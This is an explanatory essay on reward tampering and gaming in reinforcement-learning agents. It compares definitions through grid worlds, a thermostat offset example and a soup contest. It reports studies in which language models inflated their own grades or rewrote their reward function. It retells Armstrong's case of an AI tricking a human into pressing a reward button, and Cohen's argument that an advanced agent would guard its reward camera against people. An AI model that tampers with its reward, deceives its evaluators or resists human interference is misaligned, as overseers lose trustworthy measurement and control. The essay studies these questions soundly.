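# Reward tampering and tasks where influencing the measurement is the job

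## How a task, its measurement and its reward fit together

Reward tampering is a problem in the design of artificial agents that act to collect a reward. The reward is a number that should track how well the agent does its job, and the agent tampers when it raises that number by improperly interfering with whatever produces it. The idea is easy to apply to most jobs. For example, a cleaning robot tampers if it tapes over its dirt sensor instead of sweeping the floor.

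Tampering is harder to identify when the agent's job is to influence the measurement by which it is judged. A game-playing program is supposed to raise its score, an assistant rated by its users to win their approval, and a thermostat to keep a thermometer's reading close to its setting. A program that argues a case is supposed to persuade the same audience that then votes on how well it argued. If all deliberate influence on the measurement counted as tampering, nobody could do these jobs well without tampering. A definition of tampering therefore has to distinguish it from success at such jobs.

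### The agent and its reward

The vocabulary for this question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some state, such as the position of the dirt and furniture in a room that a robot vacuum cleaner is cleaning. The agent picks an action, and the action and the current state together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state yields a reward, which is a single number. The agent looks for the way of acting that maximizes the expected sum of rewards over the whole run. The designer doesn't have to describe the job to the agent, but chooses rewards that go with progress on the job and hopes that the agent that collects the most reward will also have done the job best.

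The textbook model assumes that the reward reaches the agent intact. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator, built at DeepMind, that drops this assumption. The simulator stores the reward as the distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push like any other object. Pushing the block that the simulator repositions at each update causes an error that lasts until the next update, while pushing the block that marks the zero point causes a permanent error. Rewards outside a simulator are similarly vulnerable, because the sensor, program or person that produces them is part of the world the agent acts in.

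When a passenger asks a self-driving car to take them to the station, the passenger is the *task-giver*, the person or body that sets the task and decides what counts as doing it. The *target* is the outcome the task-giver wants, here the passenger's arrival. The *evaluator* is a program in the car that compares the position from the car's satellite receiver with the station's coordinates and issues a reward when the two match. A person or a device can also be the evaluator. The number the evaluator issues is the *signal*. The *reward process* is everything between the world and the signal: the receiver, the program, the rule inside the program, and the procedure by which the manufacturer revises that rule.

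In the car's case, the passenger cares about the signal only as a way of tracking the target. In other tasks, the task-giver wants a certain signal or measurement for its own sake. That signal or measurement is then the target, and an agent that acts directly to produce it may be doing just what the task-giver asked.

### Tampering and gaming

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) worked out the vocabulary that most later literature on tampering uses or disputes. A reward function is a rule that turns information about the state into a number. They call the signal the agent receives the *observed reward*, and the number it would receive if the reward function really encouraged the intended task the *intended reward*. Both use the same general formula R. The observed reward at time t is R(S_t; Θ_t) and the intended reward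 is R(S_t; Θ*), where S_t is the state, Θ_t stands for the parameters of the rule in use at time t, and Θ* for the parameters it should have.

In a simulation, the designer can write down the intended reward. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small grid-based test worlds, pairs the reward the agent sees with a "performance function" it never sees, and evaluates the agent on that function. According to the documentation, in real cases this function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, so neither the agent nor the designer can look it up. This seriously limits the idea of a performance function and is one reason why intuitions about tampering are firmer than definitions of it.

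Reward tampering, for Everitt and colleagues, is "inappropriate agent influence on the reward process itself". They divide it into two types.

An agent can tamper with the reward function. The user hopes that the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one if certain conditions hold, typically that the agent leaves alone the source code and the feedback that trains the function. The agent tampers when it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets the right sequence of moves run arbitrary code, and a capable enough agent could use it to set the score directly. An agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. An older name for this is wireheading. It is usually compared to Olds and Milner's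 1954 experiment, in which rats pressed a button to send a current to the brain's pleasure centre and forgot to eat and sleep.

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to the reward function, so that the function stays the same but receives false information. For example, the car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to be at the station, and it stops driving. Everitt and colleagues count only changes beyond the range of variation the designer intended as tampering, so a robot isn't tampering when it turns its head and changes what its camera sees.

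The meaning of "wireheading" varies. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) use it for any manipulation of the measurement process in place of doing the task. They study language models that grade their own work, with the grade tied to the reward, so the same program is both agent and evaluator.

In 2021 Everitt and colleagues thought that the agents of the day mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That claim now needs qualification. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained language models on a series of tasks, each easier to exploit than the last. Some models went on to rewrite their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. They did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, though, and according to the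 review, such a series of training tasks may never arise naturally.

In *gaming*, by contrast, the agent gets unintended reward from a badly specified reward function without altering the reward process. Boat Race, one of DeepMind's grids, rewards the agent for stepping on arrow tiles around a circuit, which is meant to make it go round. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a text version of the grids. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept stepping on and off one arrow tile without getting any further. The sensor worked and the rule ran as written, but the rule rewarded stepping on tiles rather than progress round the circuit.

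The distinction between gaming and tampering is less clear than the boat example suggests. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering at the start of their paper, but later call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming" because it too gets reward from a reward function that has been fooled. DeepMind classifies Tomato Watering, another of the grids, as reward gaming, alongside Boat Race. But when GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 there on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one, Çağatan and Zhao considered the gap consistent with the model exploiting the observation channel, that is, getting reward for tomatoes that only looked watered. Exploiting the channel in this way would be input tampering in the 2021 vocabulary.

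Their prompts also withheld the objective. The models got the grid and the list of moves and had to guess what the grid was for, so some of the gap between the two scores may come from not knowing the task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this in Boat Race by telling one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, while a reasoning version of the same model had reached 48.42 without being told the goal. They conclude that the missing instruction is not the main cause of the failure, although adding it raised this model's score by 31 points.

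### Rocks and diamonds

The example on which Everitt and colleagues build their analysis is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds about by walking into them. One part of the grid is a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At every time step the agent receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

where d and r are two parameters, each either +1 or −1. The intended values are d = +1 and r = −1, so that diamonds earn a point and rocks cost one.

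The grid is useful because the parameters lie inside it. Each parameter has its own tile and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on that tile. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values. The run begins with the wrong values, which give positive reward for rocks and negative reward for diamonds, and the user can correct them only if the agent visits. Everitt and colleagues therefore set two conditions, that the agent must not avoid the user and must not step on the parameter tiles.

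The drawing of the grid shows one diamond and two rocks. The formula then gives the following rewards for each time step when the pieces are in the goal area.

| What the agent does | d | r | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, then brings in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, steps on the diamond tile, brings in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

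If the run is long enough to make up for the extra steps, an ordinary reward maximizer follows the strategy in the last row of the table. It sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds. It could also visit the user first and flip the rock parameter afterwards. Either way, it gets the highest observed reward in the table, but its intended reward is below zero, which is worse than if it had stood still.

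*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a 2019 post by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter about an earlier variant of the grid, uses a causal diagram to show two kinds of path from the agent's action to its reward. One path runs through the state of the world, as when the agent raises its reward by pushing a diamond into the goal area. The other runs through the parameters, as when the agent raises its reward by changing what the formula rewards. The diagram colours the first path green and the second red, but the agent doesn't see this distinction. Both paths consist of moves on a grid followed by a larger number, and an agent that maximizes the number will use whichever path increases it more, or both together.

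Once the user stands in the grid, only part of the red path is undesirable. Visiting the user also affects the reward by changing its parameters, and the designer hopes the agent will make that visit. The 2021 paper also describes an agent that goes wrong by guarding its parameters. This agent judges its plans by the current parameters and takes into account that a later change would turn its own future actions against those plans. It therefore stays off the tiles, avoids the user so that nobody corrects it, and gathers rocks. It leaves the reward function unchanged but still breaks one of the two conditions.

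The grid alone doesn't show that the agent did anything wrong in these cases. Everitt and colleagues write that whether an agent has tampered with its reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process). Someone has to add that certain tiles count as the reward function and that the agent should not avoid the user. Without those two statements, the agent has only found the arrangement of switches and pieces that earns the most reward. Their proposed fix, in which the agent judges plans by its current reward function, also requires the designer to tell the agent which tiles describe that function.

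Another task-giver could easily add something different. The 2019 variant borrows its mechanism from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which words on the board state some of the rules and the player is meant to change them by pushing the words around. Someone who set the rocks-and-diamonds grid as this sort of puzzle, with the highest total as the aim, would see the bottom row of the table as a perfect solution. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong made the general point using the older term: there is "only wireheading relative to some desired ideal goal".

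The same dependence appeared in experiments by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter. They trained an ordinary agent and one that judges by its current reward function, in the variant where the agent pushes words. The ordinary agent seemed to do better when measured by the reward collected, but the other agent did far better at the diamond-collecting task.

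## Two simple definitions of tampering and where each fails

An agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid can raise its reward by moving diamonds or by changing what the formula rewards. The simplest way to classify changes to the formula as tampering is to use a *blanket definition*, under which any deliberate action on the reward signal or its source is tampering. This definition is attractive because it doesn't mention the task, so an engineer could apply it to a vacuum cleaner or a chess program without knowing what anyone wants from either.

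### Competent work as tampering

The blanket definition, which counts any deliberate action on the reward signal as tampering, fails even on ordinary tasks. A reward maximizer chooses actions because it expects them to raise the signal, and the designer chose the rewards so that doing the task well raises it. A reward-maximizing robot that sweeps the floor well therefore raises the signal deliberately, so the definition counts its sweeping as tampering, along with every other competent act.

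The agent's own preferences don't separate sweeping from tampering either, as the rocks-and-diamonds grid showed. *AIXIjs* (2017), which documents a software demonstration of reinforcement learning agents, describes a more extreme case. One of its grids contains a tile that lets the agent alter its own sensors so that it always perceives the largest reward feasible in the program, about 10^16, which is far more than it could get by following the original reward signal. According to the document, wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward-maximizing agent to do.

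A defender of the blanket definition could stress the word "deliberate" and argue that a trained system may sweep the floor without any thought of the signal, so its sweeping isn't a deliberate action on the signal. This may be true of many real systems, but the definition then depends on motives that are hard to establish. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes games in which researchers planted exploitable flaws for AI agents to find. A recurring question in that work was whether an agent that triggers a planted flaw does so deliberately or is only exploring. Kumar and colleagues had the same difficulty with their simulator. They write that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that "actively" tampers from one that merely fails to keep the feedback mechanism working.

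### Acting on the evaluator instead of the world

A better fix is to define tampering as acting on the evaluator rather than on the world. The robot that tapes over its dirt sensor is tampering because it acts on the sensor. The sweeping robot is not, because it acts on the floor and the signal rises as a result.

Africa and Ting give a formal version of this idea. In their model the agent's reward depends on an observation o. The probability of o can depend on the state s′ that the agent's action leads to, and also on the action a itself. They call an action "task-focused" if the action makes no difference once the state is fixed:

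O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′)

An action of this kind can change the observation only by changing the state. An agent wireheads when it picks another kind of action to exploit how observations are produced.

They then prove that under certain conditions wireheading always earns more reward than doing the task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that one wireheading action is available everywhere and always yields 1, and that task-focused actions yield at most some number r below 1. Future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. An agent that wireheads at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible total. An agent that starts with a task-focused action collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r, which is positive no matter how heavily the agent discounts the future.

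Language models that grade their own answers fit this description, since they can write any answer and give it full marks. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, this way. On a summarization task, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an external measure set the reward instead, both figures were about 0.20. The repaired definition handles this case well, because the models raised their grades without improving the summaries, and nobody wanted the grades for their own sake.

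But the formula depends on what the modeller puts into the state. If the state includes the agent's latest action, the observation depends on the state alone, so every action counts as task-focused, even awarding full marks to a bad summary. When the evaluator is a person, the problem arises even if the state leaves out the agent's action, because a person's beliefs are part of the world on any ordinary description. An agent that deceives its evaluator therefore changes the state, and the favourable verdict follows from the new state. To rule this out, someone has to decide that the evaluator's beliefs aren't part of the world the agent may work on, and only the task can provide the reason for that decision.

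An example from Armstrong's 2019 post shows that the repair also fails when everyone agrees on what the agent acted on. The builders of an AI invite a human to help test it by pressing a button if the AI seems to be behaving well. The AI's reward depends entirely on whether the human presses the button, and the AI tricks the human into pressing it. The AI has acted on its evaluator, and Armstrong at first calls this a clear case of wireheading.

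He then changes one fact. The human is now a meddlesome government inspector whom the builders want to keep away from their research, and pressing the button will get rid of the inspector. The AI plays the same trick, but Armstrong argues that this time it does exactly what the builders want, and there is no wireheading. He calls this the "same software, doing the same behaviour".

In the first story the target is good behaviour, and the button is a way to check for it. In the second story the target is the button press itself. A definition of tampering based only on what the agent touched applies to both stories or to neither, so it either wrongly includes the second AI, which was doing its task, or misses the first, which cheated on its test.

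A comment on the post proposed that wireheading means an agent modifies itself to gain direct access to its reward function and sets it to the maximum, so that nothing in the outside world affects it any longer. Armstrong answered that this definition still needs the assumption that a reward set to the maximum is not what the builders actually want. His own later definition, which depends on whether the agent manipulates a "narrow measurement channel", also starts from a goal.

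### The work done by "inappropriate" and "intended"

Few authors hold the blanket view. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) comes close to its wording when it describes tampering as "direct interference with reward mechanisms". But this is a short gloss in a list of six categories of reward hacking, and "interference" suggests that the agent should not be influencing them. Most definitions contain an explicit qualifier, usually "inappropriate" or "intended".

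The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues represents these qualifiers as a subset of all state-action pairs, containing those in which the user expects the reward function to be correct. The designer has to supply this subset because it can't be derived from the rest of the model, where a single probability distribution describes how the reward parameters change from one step to the next, whether through the user's corrections or the agent's interference. A standard Markov decision process doesn't include such a subset, so it can't be used to determine whether an agent has tampered.

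The definition of input tampering needs a similar addition. Suppose an agent holds a picture of a clean room in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relationship between the complete state of the world and the observation hasn't changed. To count the picture as tampering, Everitt and colleagues look only at the relationship between the observation and the "task-relevant features" of the state, such as the dirt on the floor. These features, like the intended range of variation, depend on what the agent is meant to do.

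They explain that an agent should earn its reward by changing the state rather than the reward parameters because the user gets value from the state and "rarely (directly)" from the parameters. This is sensible for most tasks, but "rarely" leaves room for exceptions, such as a user who sets the grid as a puzzle about changing its rules.

The qualifiers would be easier to apply if tasks came with complete instructions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* notes that a description in ordinary language gives the agent its goal without listing every permitted and forbidden action. The paper's own prompts tell the agent to follow the rules of the game but don't specify what it may do with the files on the computer running the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which defines reward hacking as finding an "effective but unintended" way to obtain reward, explains that the reward and the environment's constraints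 jointly specify the task, so a designer can often trace the same exploit to a flaw in either.

The 2021 definition still gives clear answers for a car or a cleaning robot, because everyone can fill in the conditions and agree on them. To apply it to a program that has to win over a judge, someone must decide which ways of influencing the judge belong on the list, and that requires already knowing what counts as tampering in this task.

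### Tampering as a gap between signal and target

The blanket definition leaves out what the task-giver wants. The *gap definition* brings this in by defining tampering as whatever makes the signal differ from the target. One comment on Armstrong's post uses "wirehead" as shorthand for this kind of divergence between a measure and a real goal.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, supply the mathematics for it. They extend the Markov decision process with a corruption function C. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and the agent observes

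R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

A state is free of corruption if C_s leaves the true reward unchanged. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C turns any true reward into 1, the maximum, and elsewhere it changes nothing. According to a footnote, one could equally start from the observed and true reward functions and treat C as the difference between them, R̂(s) − Ṙ(s).

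The paper uses this model for corruption in general, which includes both the boat that circles for points and the agent that hijacks its reward channel. It doesn't offer the gap as a test for tampering in particular. Used that way, the gap would not distinguish tampering from gaming, and it would also count errors the agent did nothing to cause. Africa and Ting measured one such error by having models grade themselves when the grade had no effect on the reward. The average grade on summaries still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, which they attribute to ordinary overconfidence. When the grade did set the reward, the excess was about 0.92, so more than half of that gap could have existed without any incentive to inflate the grade.

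A theorem in the 2017 paper shows why an agent can't find the gap between observed and true rewards by studying the rewards it observes. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 for baking cakes. On one hypothesis, the shower is corrupt, with a true reward of 0, and the reward for baking is accurate. A second hypothesis replaces each true reward x with 1 − x and adjusts the corruption to match. The shower's true reward is then 1, as observed, and baking is corrupt, with a true reward of 0.4. The robot's observations are the same on both hypotheses, but the two true rewards add up to 1 in every state, so any way of acting that does well on one hypothesis does badly on the other.

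Everitt and colleagues conclude that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can guarantee much. They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the truth. In the worst case, any agent's regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They propose adding information from outside the reward signal, for example an assurance that some states, such as the laboratory that built the robot, are free of corruption. Armstrong's two stories have the same structure, because the AI sees the same button press in both and only the builders know which true reward goes with it.

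### Ranking behaviour by a proxy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare rankings instead of single rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls their definition "canonical". It starts from two reward functions, such as a true reward and a proxy that stands in for it. A *policy* is a complete way of acting, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

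J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, a switch from one policy to the other looks like an improvement on one measure and makes things worse on the other.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. The proxy and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy never gives a higher score for cleaning fewer rooms. The two rewards still differ when the kitchen is clean, since only the owner's reward counts it, but this does no harm because it never reverses the order of two policies. For a task-giver choosing between policies, checking for such reversals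 is better than measuring the difference between the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues call the true and corrupted rewards of the 2017 model "exactly analogous" to their own true reward and proxy, and they treat tampering as a special case of hacking. They admit that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. Over all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank the policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal.

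Gap-based tests work where the target and the signal are separate. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a reward-hacking testbed, has a proxy reward and a true reward. A model can get a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0 only by editing one of two files, so comparing the files before and after finds every case. The gap and the forbidden action coincide here because the designers built the testbed that way.

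### When the target is the signal

The gap definition fails in tasks where the task-giver wants the signal itself. For example, an agent might enter soup in a contest where a judge marks it from 0 to 10. One owner wants good soup and uses the judge to find out whether it is good, while another wants only the mark. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the agent does | Mark | Quality of the soup | Gap if the target is good soup | Gap if the target is the mark |
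|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks well | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooks badly and bribes the judge | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Cooks nothing and rewrites the mark sheet | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

For the owner who wants good soup, the gap definition gives the right answers. Cooking well passes, while the bribe and the forged sheet produce large gaps. For the owner who wants the mark, the last column contains only zeros. This would be true whatever numbers we chose, because if the true reward is the observed reward, R̂(s) − Ṙ(s) is zero in every state, however the agent reached it.

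Skalse and colleagues' test gives the same result. If J₁ and J₂ are the same function, the pair is hackable only if one policy scores both lower and higher than another, which is impossible. They note that equivalent reward functions are always unhackable and call this case relatively uninteresting, which is fair because they are asking when it is safe to optimize a proxy. But an owner who wants the mark itself has given the agent exactly this case, so bribery and forgery pass the test just as cooking does.

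The blanket definition counts all three rows of the table as tampering, because in each the agent acts to raise the mark. So for this kind of task, the blanket definition is too broad and the gap definition is too narrow. Most people would want a definition that allows cooking, rules out forging the mark sheet, and treats the bribe differently depending on the kind of contest.

An obvious fix is to say that the second owner wants the mark an unbribed judge would give, with no one altering it afterward. The gap then returns, because an honest judge would have given the bad soup 3 instead of 10. This is a good fix, but it relies on a more detailed statement of the target, which includes the condition the judge must be in. The same fix would be a mistake in a party game where players may bribe the judge.

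Looking for the gap inside the measurement channel doesn't help either. Kumar and colleagues measure corruption in their simulator by comparing the value that goes into a register, the pair of blocks that stores the reward, with the value that comes out. This comparison doesn't involve the target, so the gap doesn't vanish when the target is the signal. But if someone asks the agent to make the register read as high as possible, an agent that pushes the blocks apart does what it was asked, and the measure shows heavy corruption. Like the blanket definition, the measure would then count success as tampering. Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the intended tasks "will typically not include interacting with registers".

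### Is the trick on the inspector still wrong?

One objection to Armstrong's verdict on the inspector is that it seems perverse to define tampering so that an AI that deceives a public official has simply done its job. The AI has done something wrong, and so have its builders.

The reply is that wronging a third party is different from corrupting a measurement. If a delivery robot cuts through a crowded playground to arrive sooner, it endangers the children, but the reward for arriving is accurate because the robot did arrive. We can condemn what it did without calling it tampering. In the same way, the builders in Armstrong's second story wanted the inspector to press the button, and the reward is accurate because the inspector pressed it. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar line in the 2021 paper. They agree that very capable AI systems should ultimately follow moral principles, but they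 limit their analysis of tampering to a single intended task.

Skalse and colleagues offer support to someone who still objects. They consider treating the reward for a narrow task as a proxy for broad human values, and conclude that the two will always be hackable. Tricking the inspector scores perfectly by the button but badly by broad values, so the gap reappears and the AI's trick counts as tampering.

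This position is coherent, but it would also count the delivery robot as tampering, along with any agent that gained reward by doing harm. Tampering would no longer be a distinct kind of failure, which matters because the remedies differ. Africa and Ting argue that a designer should respond to a badly specified objective by specifying it better, and to wireheading by building a system in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal. Securing the button wouldn't help an inspector whose visit the builders want to cut short.

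The reply misses part of the objection. An inspector's approval normally informs someone other than the builders. If the inspector's press also goes on record as the government's finding that the AI behaves well, then the trick has corrupted the government's measurement. The government is a task-giver too, because it gave the inspector the task of finding out about the AI. An official who later reviewed the case could rightly report that the AI had tampered with the inspection, even though the builders' own reward process had worked as they wished.

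## Keeping a reading in range: which link in the chain is the target

When a device has to keep a temperature reading between two values, the reading comes near the end of a chain of causes, and the task-giver may care about any link in that chain. The same action can therefore be good work for one task-giver and tampering for another. This is true even though the job seems easier than that of an AI that deals with inspectors, since there is only one number and nobody has to form an opinion.

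### From the air in a room to a reward

Picture a thermostat on the wall of a flat. The air in the room mixes with the air around the device, and that air warms or cools the sensor element, a small part whose electrical resistance depends on its temperature. A chip turns the resistance into degrees, adds a correction called the offset, and displays the result. The offset is useful because a device on a cold outer wall reads too low, and the installer can type in a degree or two to make up for it. Finally, a program reads the display and issues the reward. The chain is:

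room air → air at the sensor → sensor element → displayed number → reward

Suppose an agent runs this system for eight hours and earns one point for every minute the display shows between 20 and 22 °C. The flat starts at 14 °C. The agent can light the furnace, switch on a small heat lamp beside the sensor, or open the settings menu and raise the offset by 7 degrees. The designer subtracts the cost of fuel and electricity from the points. The figures are invented.

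| What the agent does | Minutes until the display is in range | Points | Cost | Net reward | Room air | Air at the sensor | Display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights the furnace | 40 | 440 | 120 | 320 | 21 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| Switches on the lamp | 10 | 470 | 5 | 465 | 14 °C | 21 °C | 21 °C |
| Raises the offset | 1 | 479 | 0 | 479 | 14 °C | 14 °C | 21 °C |

An agent that maximizes its net reward raises the offset. Even if heating were free, running the furnace would earn 39 points less than raising the offset, because a room takes longer to warm up than a setting takes to change.

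If the task is to warm the flat for a tenant, the furnace is the right choice. The other two actions leave the flat at 14 °C while the display reads 21 °C.

Now suppose a biologist has put the thermostat in a cold store, with a specimen beside the sensor. The specimen has to stay at 21 °C and everything else at 14 °C. The lamp does this. The furnace would also keep the specimen warm, but at 24 times the cost, and it would spoil the rest of the store. Raising the offset would leave the specimen at 14 °C while the display showed nothing wrong.

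An engineer testing the same thermostat on a workbench wants to see whether the display can hold a steady number between 20 and 22. Raising the offset is a sensible way to do this. Using the lamp or the furnace would also put 21 on the display, but it would waste time and power.

An action early in the chain usually carries through to the later links, which is why the furnace produces the wanted temperature or reading in all three tasks. Acting on the earliest reachable link is therefore a cautious rule for an agent that isn't sure what its task is. The rule can't replace knowing the task, though, because it would protect the tenant but ruin the biologist's cold store.

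### What the agent can learn from its reward

The agent's rewards would be the same whichever of these people had set the task. If it had only ever used the furnace, then the room temperature, the air temperature at the sensor and the displayed temperature would have risen together, so its past rewards would be consistent with any of the three being the target.

Philosophers face a version of this problem in explaining what thoughts and instruments represent. On a causal theory, a representation is about whatever causes it, but every representation has many causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a symbol that ought to mean dogs because dogs cause it, but that a blow to the head might also cause. One way to pick out the right cause is to ask what the representation's function is. The philosopher Fred Dretske applied this idea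 to the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends as the temperature changes. Smoke indicates fire, though that isn't its function. The strip's function is to indicate temperature, and for Dretske this makes it a representation of temperature.

The answer helps only if we know which temperature is meant. The strip bends with its own temperature, which follows that of the surrounding air, which follows that of the room. The function of the tenant's thermostat is to track the room's temperature, and the biologist's is to track the temperature of the air beside the specimen. The two strips can be identical and bend in the same way, so their different functions must come from how people use them.

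Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) found the same difficulty in reinforcement learning in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. In their thought experiment, which they retell in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always correct, so measuring goodness is not a problem. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees.

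To plan well, an agent needs a hypothesis about where its reward comes from. The reward might equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and both hypotheses fit everything that has happened so far. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal (far) and proximal (near) models, terms he takes from what philosophers call the problem of distal content. He also points out that there are other candidates, such as the number in the wire behind the camera.

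The agent can test the two models by putting a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on it tries to maximize the number the camera reads. Cohen and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would secure its camera against every possible disturbance, including people, and that humanity would not survive this.

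The thermostat agent can run the same kind of test. It switches on the lamp and the points keep coming although the room is at 14 °C, so the reward doesn't depend on the room. It switches the lamp off and raises the offset, and the points still come, so the reward doesn't depend on the air at the sensor either. It would get the same results in the flat, in the cold store and on the workbench, so the test identifies what triggers the reward but not what the task-giver wants. If the agent concluded that the display is what matters, it would be right only on the workbench. Cohen and colleagues write that their idealized agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", where the message is the reward and the referent is whatever the task-giver meant the reward to indicate.

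One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent the difference by putting paper in front of the camera during training and signalling that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that if the signal is a button, the agent can adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. In the flat, a designer could withhold points whenever the lamp is on. The agent's experience would then fit both "keep the room warm" and "keep the display in range with the lamp off", and raising the offset would still satisfy the longer rule. Cohen thinks that enough training of this kind might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like others to look into it.

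### Which agents would run the test

The argument doesn't apply to every agent. According to Cohen, a chess program would probably never run such a test. "I get a reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game, and it is hard to see what experiment the program could run by moving pawns. An agent that can only switch a furnace on and off is in a similar position. One that can also reach the lamp and the settings menu could easily run experiments.

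The agent also has to look far enough ahead. If it cares only about the next few rewards, an experiment takes up much of the time it cares about, and Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't behave this way.

*MONA* (2025) uses a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox to show why planning matters. An agent has to push a block into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a block go in. There are two blocks, and if the agent pushes one in front of the camera, it can collect its reward more than once. Each block in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, so a detour of fewer than 100 steps to get a second reward raises the total. An agent that considered only its next reward would have no reason to make the detour, because blocking the camera takes extra steps and earns nothing by itself.

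The podcast's hosts raised a more basic objection. Some researchers, including Alex Turner, argue that training uses reward to select agents, and that the resulting agent needn't want reward or even know about it. A system trained only on the furnace might simply have learned a habit of lighting it. Cohen accepts that narrow training can produce such a system, but his argument concerns agents that have to work out their goals as they go along, for example in a series of unfamiliar video games. These agents must treat some of their observations, such as the score, as evidence of what they should be doing, and they may be able to interfere with those observations. This is a fair reply for flexible agents, but it doesn't settle how many useful systems will need to be this flexible.

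### Changes beyond the intended range

If the agent can't find the target from its rewards, the designer has to state it. The test for input tampering that Everitt and colleagues propose starts from such a statement. They write the observation that the reward function receives as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t)

where S_t contains the features of the world that matter for the task and Θ^O_t describes how the observation depends on them. The agent tampers if it influences Θ^O_t so that it falls outside an intended range. A footnote gives a rough way to find this dependence, which is to ask what would happen to the observation if someone intervened on the feature. In the flat, if someone set the room to 14 °C, the display should show 14. With the lamp on, it shows 21.

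In the thermostat example, Θ^O can be a single number, the difference between what the reward program reads and the true value of the target. The three actions change it as follows.

| What the agent does | Target: room air | Target: air at the sensor | Target: displayed number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights the furnace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches on the lamp | +7 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises the offset | +7 | +7 | 0 |

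These figures agree with the verdicts for the tenant, the biologist and the engineer. The engineer's column contains only zeros, but tampering is still possible on the workbench. If the reward program reads the display through a camera, the agent could hold up a photograph of a display showing 21, and the program would read 21 whatever the real display showed. An agent can tamper as long as at least one link lies between the target and the reward.

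The test also handles maintenance well. Suppose the sensor is on a cold wall and reads 3 degrees too low. An agent that heats the flat until the display shows 21 will bring the room to 24. Raising the offset by 3 first changes the measurement, but it brings Θ^O from −3 to 0, where the tenant wants it. A rule against changing the settings would forbid this repair.

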